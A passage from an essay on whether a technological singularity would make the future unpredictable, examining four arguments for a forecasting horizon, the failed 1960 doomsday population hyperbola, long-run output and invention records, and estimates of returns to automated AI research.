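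In *"Life after death" in ordinary differential equations with a non-Lipschitz singularity*, Drivas and Mailybaev (2018) prove something similar for a class of equations with one solution up to a singular point and infinitely many after it. They smooth the equation in a tiny region around the point, then shrink the region to nothing. In some cases, every smoothing within a wide class leads to the same continuation. They also mention shock waves in one dimension, where adding a slight viscosity, or internal friction, selects a single solution and makes prediction possible again.

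The mathematical argument is valid but establishes very little. It is also the only one of the four that depends on an asymptote, so it doesn't apply if growth follows Kurzweil's double exponential or a feedback loop with a minimum round length. Even before t*, an equation for A gives no information about who governs or how people live, so forecasters of those things lose little when the equation stops working.

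### A horizon that shrinks with the doubling time

Another argument depends on the speed of change:

1. A forecast about society stays reliable for a roughly fixed number of technological doublings.
2. The doubling time is getting shorter.
3. The number of years that a forecast can cover therefore shrinks in proportion.

Suppose the fixed number is two. The last column of the table shows how much technology would grow during a 30-year mortgage.

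| Doubling time | Reach of a forecast | Growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 50 years | 2.3-fold |
| 2 years | 4 years | about 33,000-fold |
| 2 months | 4 months | about 10^54-fold |

With a doubling time of 25 years, a government can plan a reservoir for the next half-century. If the doubling time were two years, its forecasts would hold for about one term of office, and if it were two months, they might be out of date before a legislature could act on them.

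This argument depends only on change being rapid. A steady doubling every two months would shorten forecasts to four months even if growth never accelerated again. Marc Stiegler's 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes the Singularity without reference to greater minds, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people.

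Fast progress alone doesn't put any date permanently beyond forecasting. If the doubling time stays at two months, the horizon is always four months away, so every date eventually comes within reach. With an asymptote, the horizon never gets past t*. On the hyperbola dA/dt = A², the next two doublings always take three-quarters of the remaining time. A forecaster with a year left can see nine months ahead, and one with a month left about three weeks. For a weaker feedback with ε = 0.39, as in the software illustration by Li and colleagues, two doublings take about 42% of the remaining time, or seven months at the start.

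The first premise is the doubtful one, because the number of doublings a forecast survives depends on its subject. Someone who forecast Moore's law in 1971 would have been roughly right for over 20 doublings. A forecast of how people would use the chips would probably have failed much sooner. A forecast that lasts 20 doublings would still reach more than three years ahead if the doubling time were two months. Other forecasts, such as the date of the next solar eclipse, hardly depend on technology.

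### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history is unpredictable however fast technology grows. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that theorists such as Karl Marx could discover the laws of historical development and use them to foretell its next stages. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the reasoning from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is:

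1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper defended it by saying that people can't anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper found his reasoning convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof. He later published a more formal argument that no scientific predictor, whether a person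 or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. When Marx published his account of capitalism's weaknesses, he gave capitalists knowledge they could use to avoid the revolution he predicted. A widely believed forecast of a singularity could likewise change what people do about it.

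Popper's argument applied in 1800 as much as it does now, because it doesn't depend on an asymptote or on rapid change. It therefore doesn't set a date beyond which nothing can be predicted. Forecasts get worse as more discoveries come between the forecaster and the event, and acceleration matters only because it fits more discoveries into each year.

Popper ruled out predicting events only to the extent that growing knowledge may influence them, and he accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. Astronomers can turn conditional predictions into unconditional ones about eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself.

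If Popper is right that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, the asymptote is as doubtful as anything that might lie beyond it. A claim that technology will reach an asymptote in 2036 is an unconditional prediction about the growth of knowledge, and it usually rests on a trend. Popper warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

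One reply is to distinguish the content of future knowledge from its amount. A librarian can estimate how many physics papers will appear next year without knowing what any of them will contain. Chip engineers kept up with Moore's law through inventions that nobody could have described in 1971. Popper's reason for the second premise applies to content, so it may not rule out forecasting the growth rate. But then it may not rule out forecasting amounts beyond the asymptote either.

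Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but finds that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. The first premise, that knowledge shapes history, is a generalisation about what drives history, and Popper has to assume that it will continue to hold.

### Minds greater than our own

Vinge's own argument concerns who, or what, will be making the decisions:

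1. People will create minds much more intelligent than their own.
2. Those minds will drive later events.
3. People cannot foresee what much greater minds will do.
4. People therefore cannot foresee later events.

Vinge's 1993 essay compared people with other animals to show how large the difference might be. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such tests much faster still to bring an equally radical change. He said he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after they arrived, and he compared it to the rise of humankind.

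In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, Vinge distinguished his argument from von Neumann's idea that technological progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge's fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than people, and the creative impetus would then no longer come from people.

Vinge drew some of his evidence from his fellow science-fiction writers, whose job was to imagine the distant future in detail. In 1983 he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. By 1993 he was writing that more and more of these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires now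 seemed to belong to a posthuman age, as galactic ones once had.

The writers' difficulty is real but is weak evidence about forecasting. A novelist needs characters whose motives and conversations human readers can follow, while a forecaster may need to know only whether an economy will use more energy or whether people will still be alive. Writing novels about the future could therefore become impossible long before these broader forecasts do.

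This argument doesn't depend on an asymptote or rapid growth. Even if machine intelligence rose slowly and steadily, it would eventually pass the human level, and the third premise would apply from some point after that. How convincing the premise is depends on what "greater" means. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. A humanlike mind running a million times as fast as a person would live through a year in about 32 seconds. People couldn't keep up with it, but with enough time they could presumably follow its reasoning. To illustrate strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If the gap between people and machines were like that, extra time wouldn't help people follow the machines' reasoning.

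Vinge stated this claim more strongly in some places than in others. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he described things as "completely unknowable beyond that point". He was less absolute in his 1993 essay, where he predicted, for example, that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate with one another at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued that people could foresee some features of a world with such minds.

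### How small differences could decide the aftermath

Vinge thought people could still influence what follows the singularity, because they set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, which takes only a small push, though it may not be clear which push is right. In the growth models, a small difference before the asymptote can become a large one.

If two rival developers follow the hyperbolic curves A = 1/(1 − t) and A = 1/(1.01 − t), the second starts only 1% behind. At t = 0.9, their levels are 10 and 9.1. At t = 0.99 they are 100 and 50, and at t = 0.999 they are 1,000 and 91. Ord warns of this effect in AI development, where a strong feedback loop would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

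The outcome of such a race could determine much of what follows. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly what society each of two developers would create with a decisive lead, but thinks each is equally likely to get it. If the two societies would have different laws, the forecaster can't be more than 50% confident about which laws will be in force a century later, even if each society would be perfectly stable. Uncertainty about a few weeks of the race carries over to everything that depends on its result. The forecaster can still make conditional predictions, such as "if this developer wins, these laws will follow".

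A process that is negligible before the transition can also dominate afterwards. Two curves that follow dA/dt = A² except for their ceilings, one at 1,000 and the other at a million, differ by about 2% at t = 0.9 but by a factor of about a thousand at t = 1.02. Someone who could measure technology only to within 5% at t = 0.9 could not tell which curve it would follow.

Ruffenach (2026), in *Wave collapse proliferation as a mechanism for anomalous dissipation and spontaneous stochasticity*, found similar behaviour in simulated waves whose height becomes infinite in a finite time. Either of two small effects can stop this collapse. One is a kind of friction, and the other weakens the wave's tendency to focus itself when it gets very intense. As Ruffenach made these effects smaller, both versions approached the same wave before the collapse but differed afterwards, because friction removed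 part of the wave's total intensity and the other effect did not. Tiny random disturbances also led to very different later waves. This unpredictability came from a growing number of interacting collapses. A single collapse had almost no lasting effect, so a blow-up does not by itself make the aftermath unpredictable.

This unpredictability is worse than ordinary chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, but better measurements still help. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error always extends the reliable forecast by two days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids can't be predicted beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial error. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one day, the next adds half a day, and so on. Then no number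 of halvings would add more than four days in total. Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doubling times adds up in the same way.

Even beyond a horizon of this kind, it can sometimes be possible to predict the exact probabilities of different outcomes, though not which one will occur. *Statistical determinism in non-Lipschitz dynamical systems* (Drivas, Mailybaev and Raibekas, 2020), which quotes Lorenz's proposal, studies equations in which a solution reaches a singular point and then leaves it along one of many paths. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, vanishingly small noise makes the path random, but with probabilities that don't depend on the details of the noise.

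We don't know whether societies magnify small differences in this way, since nobody has equations for them comparable to those for waves. Sandberg thinks it is important to find out whether major transitions are convergent or divergent, meaning whether similar circumstances would produce similar forms of organisation or different ones. Some outcomes may converge while others diverge. If the two rival developers faced the same ceiling of 1,000, both would end up very close to it. The 1% difference at the start would not affect the final level of technology, but it could still decide which developer got there first and what it did with the lead.

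### Three kinds of ignorance

The claim that "nothing" can be predicted covers three kinds of ignorance. Imagine a doctor in 1900 who is forecasting the next hundred years of medicine:

- **Details.** The doctor correctly expects deaths from infection to fall but doesn't know which drugs will bring this about.
- **Broad outcomes.** The doctor doesn't know whether such deaths will rise or fall, but can name both possibilities and give odds on each.
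- **Which outcomes are possible.** The doctor can't list "criminals shut down a hospital by attacking its computers" among the threats to patients, because nobody in 1900 had the concepts needed to describe it.

Someone who lacks only the details can still make useful plans, and someone unsure of the broad outcome can prepare for each possibility. Planning is harder when we don't know what is possible, because a forecaster can't give odds on an outcome nobody has thought of. The four arguments differ in which of these three kinds of ignorance they give us reason to expect.

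| Argument | What it requires | Position of the horizon | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | An asymptote | At t* | The value of A |
| Speed | Rapid change | A few doublings ahead | Details first, then broad outcomes |
| Popper's | Discoveries that influence events | No particular date | The content of discoveries, and possibilities that only they reveal |
| Vinge's | Much greater minds that drive events | When such minds take over | Their methods, and perhaps some of the possible outcomes |

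Much of Vinge's 1993 essay concerns broad outcomes that he could describe without knowing which would occur: human extinction, a world in which people are to machines what animals now are to people, and a golden age with something close to immortality. But he also suspected that the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that it might be unclear how many there were or whether one had survived. If he was right, whether people had survived might not have a yes-or-no answer either, and a forecast that divided 100% of the probability between extinction and survival could leave out what actually happened.

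## What the record of population, output and invention shows

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna where researchers marked the date.

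The case for a singularity often appeals to history, so the failed forecast is worth examining. If population, output or invention followed a curve with an asymptote for centuries, the feedback loop in the growth models once worked, and something stopped it. Otherwise, past acceleration is a poor reason to expect an asymptote.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the growth of animal populations. With constant birth and death rates, a population grows exponentially. In a confined space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, crowding usually slows growth until the numbers level off along a logistic curve. Humans, they argued, are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. As the coalitions widen, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. More people then make the coalition more effective, so the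 growth rate rises with the number of people N:

growth rate = a·N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants. This is the general growth law with population in place of A and an excess exponent ε of 1/k. Its solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is another constant. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and chose the constants that fitted best:

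N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

They gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The exponent of 0.99 makes ε about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple model. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The researchers also calculated that doomsday could have been dated to within 300 years using the evidence available in Charlemagne's time, 110 years in Elizabeth I's and 30 years in Napoleon's.

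It is hard to tell how seriously they meant it. In 1960, *Time* reported that von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter about the article, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. The article's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady, which in 1960 would have meant halving the birth rate to just over two children per family.

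### How the forecast failed

The table compares the formula with actual population, in billions. The actual figures up to 1990 are the ones Kremer used.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For three decades, the formula's population estimates were too low. They were still more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, notes that actual population was still above the formula's estimate in 1994, about halfway between publication and doomsday. The estimate overtook the actual population around that time, and within 30 years it was almost six times the actual figure.

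The population's growth rate fell below the formula's curve about two decades before the population itself did. The formula required annual growth to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as the economist David Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Because growth had exceeded the required rate in the 1960s, the population did not fall below the curve until the 1990s.

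Hyperbolic growth could not have lasted much longer in any case. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people, so growth of 14% a year would require each of them to have a baby more often than every two years. But growth slowed long before it reached that biological limit. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, so the cut that the peoplo-stat was meant to achieve has happened.

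### One hyperbola or several

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits all of it. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and population rose by a factor of 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually along a curve with its asymptote in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and population moved onto a much steeper curve with its asymptote in 2030. Yakovenko attributes this shift to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

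This weakens the claim about Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's curves, extrapolating the trend before 1700 puts the asymptote 1,100 years later than extrapolating the trend after 1700. The earlier fit gave a more stable date partly because it assumed one power law for the whole period.

Yakovenko's own forecast also depends on his choice of curve. To avoid the infinity, he replaces the asymptote with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. Current estimates of about 8.3 billion already exceed that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The predicted fall is much less plausible. Deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year, which is more than the total number of people who die each year now, about 60 million. The United Nations expects the population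 to peak in the mid-2080s.

A simpler test doesn't involve fitting a curve. If ε is 1, the growth rate divided by population should be the same in every period. The last column of this table, calculated from the population figures in Kremer's paper, shows the annual growth rate in percentage points per billion people alive at the start of the period.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
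|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9 |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| 1–200 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7 |
| 1300–1400 | 360 | −0.03% | −0.1 |
| 1700–1750 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5 |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 |
| 1900–1920 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 0.7 |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.4 |

From 1700 to 1970 the last column is nearly constant, as a hyperbola requires, even though population rose sixfold. Before 1700 it varies enormously. Between 1000 BCE and the first centuries CE, population more than tripled but growth slowed.

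Kremer's regressions still support the model over the whole period, because they measure errors in absolute terms, and early growth rates were so low that even large proportional errors barely affect the fit. He also points out that average growth rose over very long periods, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073% between then and 1600. Acceleration is therefore well established, but a hyperbola is only one shape that would produce those averages, and two or three abrupt increases would too.

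### Regions that the sea cut off from one another

Kremer's other evidence comes from isolated regions and doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. If more people produce more inventions, a large region should advance faster than a small one, provided that they can't learn from each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age created roughly these conditions by flooding the land bridges between several inhabited regions. Kremer compared them as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact. The last column shows the population density that his simple model predicts when he sets its strength to match the Old World.

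| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of a fifth region, tiny Flinders Island, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

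Those odds compare the theory only with pure chance. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and that alone could have produced the same order. The population figures are uncertain too. Kremer puts Tasmania's population at 1,200 to 5,000, but in 1833 the newspaper owner Henry Melville estimated that 20,000 people had lived there before Europeans came. That would have made Tasmania about ten times as densely populated as mainland Australia.

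The model also predicts rankings better than densities. It underestimates the density of the Americas by a factor of six, and matching the Old World requires feedback about six times as strong as Kremer's regressions on world population imply. He suggests possible reasons, including errors in the estimates for 10,000 BCE and differences in land quality. The comparison moderately supports the idea that larger populations invent more, but it can't show that the feedback was strong enough for an asymptote, because weaker feedback would produce the same ranking.

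### World output

Economic output might be a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate than population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates that gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

Earlier modellers had mostly fitted smooth curves. Roodman's growth law includes random shocks, which can represent an epidemic or an early invention and whose effects carry forward. In one simulated history, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. The fitted model has an excess exponent of 0.55 and gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped the shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The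 median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Those odds assume that the growth law is correct and will keep holding. Other choices of data give different dates:

| Data | Median date of the asymptote |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output raised or lowered to allow for error | 2043 or 2050 |
| Output over a million years, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
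| Output over a million years, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Another series of estimates, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Roodman's preferred series gave a median date for the asymptote of 2031 when he ended it in 2000 and 2047 when he extended it to 2019. Adding 19 years of data therefore made the median date 16 years later. Output would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 if it had followed a smooth hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 and an asymptote in 2047. Actual growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000.

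Roodman tested the fit by measuring how unusual each observation was, given only the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, so growth in the 19th century was faster than the earlier trend implied. Growth has been slower than predicted in recent decades, with output persistently low relative to the simulated paths since 1990. When he applied the model to income per person, the median simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE, so the model clearly doesn't fit that series.

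Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. In one simulation, he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes. Output took off as before, but resources then collapsed and output fell to zero.

The output record also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Until about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, so historians estimate early output largely from population. The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. For another widely used series, according to the economist Robin Hanson (2000), the economic historian Brad De Long found that output per person rose with population growth between about 1850 and 1950, and used that relationship to fill in missing incomes for earlier periods. The population and output curves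 before 1800 therefore agree partly because of how the output data were constructed.

The population figures are uncertain. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied many of them, denied having ["just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."] For the time before farming, researchers usually multiply the settled area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Such estimates rise whenever people reach a new continent, even if technology hasn't improved. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that data this speculative can't establish a smooth hyperbola, and that separate jumps with the arrival of farming and industry explain the record at least as well. Roodman's adjustments for error don't address this objection, because they scale the early figures up or down together, which doesn't test for jumps.

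Hanson had already modelled history roughly this way, as a sum of exponentials that grow at different rates. Suppose one part of the economy doubles every 1,000 years, and another starts a trillion times smaller but doubles every 15 years. After 500 years, the fast part is still less than 1% of the total. It overtakes the slow part after about 600 years, and by year 700 it makes up about 99% of the total. Overall growth accelerates from 0.07% to nearly 5% a year but then stays at that rate, so there is no vertical asymptote.

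Hanson identified three modes of growth, associated with toolmaking, farming and industry, and projected from them a fourth with a doubling time measured in days. Roodman points out that an endless series of such revolutions would still produce a singularity. But three cases are very little evidence for a fourth, let alone an infinite series. The date of the singularity would also depend on when each new mode arrives, which can't be predicted from the growth of the current one.

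The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern statistics rather than ancient data. If computers were about to take over most production, for example, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be earning a rising share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate AI systems capable of doing much research, so they are better evidence about the computer age until then than about automated research.

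### Invention

In the growth models, technology is what accelerates, so a direct record of invention would be the best evidence. But there is no agreed unit for counting inventions.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* describes a chart by Peter Peeters that plots how long it took to put each of a dozen fundamental discoveries to practical use. The delays got shorter along a line that reached zero in 2000. Beyond that date the line gives negative delays, which would mean that people used discoveries before making them. Delays have not disappeared, since the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, still has no practical use. The chart probably also exaggerated the trend, because it could not include recent discoveries that nobody had yet put to use.

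Principia Cybernetica Web concedes that even a delay of zero would not mean infinite progress. It would only mean that people applied discoveries as soon as they made them, even if discoveries were rare. Peeters also extrapolated to zero to "predict" the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974, but the method didn't work for the Second World War. Someone free to choose the variable and period can find an asymptote at many different dates, or none at all.

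The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the opposite conclusion in 2005. He counted important innovations in a published history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. But population grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2000, so the number of innovations per year could still have risen while the rate per person fell. Huebner's count also depends on which innovations historians considered important, and they may not yet recognize the importance of recent ones. His result is best read as a rough long-run counterpart to the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

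Andrey Korotayev, whose population model Sandberg described, accepts that technology grew hyperbolically for millennia but expects the asymptote to mark the start of a slowdown. In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, he divides history into four ages. Hunting and gathering lasted 30,000 years, farming and trade 9,400, and commerce and industry 525. The fourth, which he calls the cyber age, began in 1955 and should last 135 to 160 years. He says one singularity occurred in 2018, and another period of acceleration will begin around 2030 and reach its own singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

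The two dates are 88 years apart, which suggests that this method allows a lot of freedom. The ages also don't shorten by a regular factor. The second was about a third as long as the first, and the third was about an eighteenth as long as the second. To support his expectation of a slowdown, Korotayev said that experts foresaw AI breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields, but AI has since advanced much more broadly. He may still be right that important patents have become rarer since the 1950s and 1960s, but this depends on who decides which patents are important.

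### Why population left the curve

The break from hyperbolic growth has two main explanations. One is that growth was never hyperbolic. On this view, a few abrupt increases in growth, with guesswork filling the gaps between them, happened to resemble a smooth curve with an asymptote in the 21st century. The other is that a real feedback loop broke when extra wealth stopped producing extra people.

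The second explanation relies on the demographic transition, the shift from large to small families that usually accompanies rising incomes. This shift breaks the link in Kremer's simple model from better technology to more people, and so to more inventors. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth theory combined with the demographic transition can explain both the long acceleration of world output and 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies.

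In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko argues instead for a physical limit, that population can't keep changing faster and faster once the time it needs for substantial growth approaches a human lifetime. This resembles Ord's minimum generation time, but such a minimum would leave population growing exponentially at its maximum rate, whereas the growth rate has halved since 1968. The fall in births therefore needs a separate explanation, and rising incomes provide one.

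Poor data may explain one part of the record, and a break in the feedback between population and invention may explain another. Population figures from before 1700 are too rough and irregular to establish a hyperbola, so the apparent fit of one curve to all of history may well be an artefact. After 1700 the data are much better, and the growth rate stayed roughly proportional to population for more than two centuries. Bad data can't explain that pattern or the sharp change that followed. But medicine, sanitation and fossil fuels could have raised population growth in those centuries even if a larger population had done nothing to speed up invention.

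Steady growth in the United States is hard to reconcile with the loop. Roodman notes that American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Over that period, world population growth more than tripled and then halved. If a larger population speeds up discovery, these swings should have left some trace in the world's leading economy. One possible explanation is that only a small and changing share of people did research while ideas were getting harder to find. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes population a poor measure of research effort and weakens the population hyperbola as evidence about technology.

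Better evidence about early populations would help to distinguish between the explanations. If archaeologists and geneticists found that the growth rate stayed flat for thousands of years after farming spread, regardless of population size, the record would favour separate jumps. A loop would be more likely if growth rose steadily with population in several regions that had no contact with one another. Kremer's comparison of five isolated societies would also be stronger with more cases. Pacific islands could provide dozens, and researchers could compare islands that differ in size but have similar climates and crops.

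The order in which births fell across countries could test whether rising incomes broke the second half of the loop, from wealth to people. If they did, births should have fallen first where incomes rose first, without food shortages forcing them down. Kremer attributes the recent slowdown in population growth to higher incomes, not to wars or epidemics. This test can't confirm the first half, from people to ideas, because births could fall with income even if population had never affected invention.

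AI could test both halves together. If money can buy artificial researchers, extra wealth will once again produce extra inventors, even without population growth. If growth stopped accelerating because the link between wealth and inventors broke, it should then accelerate again, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly or another bottleneck slows it. If the hyperbolic trend was only an artefact, history gives no particular reason to expect this, and the case for acceleration must depend on measurements of AI research itself.

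## Whether automated AI research is past the threshold

AI could restore the link from wealth to inventors, because a company whose AI systems become cheaper to run can immediately put more of them to work on research. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens each in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second, Chan and colleagues estimate a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by leading companies. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

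A workforce of that size would speed up research once, but progress on a fixed stock of computers would keep accelerating only if the returns ratio r were above 1. No company has automated all of its AI research, so the evidence comes from the history of AI software and from companies that have automated part of the work.

### Estimates of r from past progress

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers measure efficiency by the computing power software needs to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a given accuracy at labelling photographs. Suppose this requirement halves every nine months while the number of researchers doubles every year. Over three years, efficiency doubles four times and research effort three times, so r is 4/3. This is Jones's long-run formula, g = r·n, solved for r. The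 method works only if both growth rates have been steady. If a burst of hiring has just begun to speed up progress, the ratio understates r.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the exponents for three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The 90% intervals for r in the separate subfields are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and from 0.38 to 2.71 for the third.

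*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, collects other estimates. In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared doubling times in several fields with the growth of inputs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, bases its estimate on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues based theirs on computer chess.

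| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at about 1.39 and there were no other obstacles, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. If r were 0.83, as in chess, progress would slow down after full automation unless people kept adding computers.

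### Inputs that grew together

The most serious problem with the estimates is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years as the research workforce, which the ranges in the table don't capture. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the larger experiments they could run. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates of r too high for a world in which AI labour grows and computing power does not.

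Tadepalli's figures show how large the error could be. Software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. In natural logarithms, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86. But spending on computing power has grown about 3.7-fold a year, and it makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If one-third of the credit goes to staff and two-thirds to computing power, combined research input has grown at a rate of 1.15. The same record then supports three quite different returns:

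| Assumption | Return that drives the feedback |
|---|---|
| Staff alone produce progress | 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 |
| Both inputs matter, and better software makes both go further | 0.92 / 1.15 = 0.80 |
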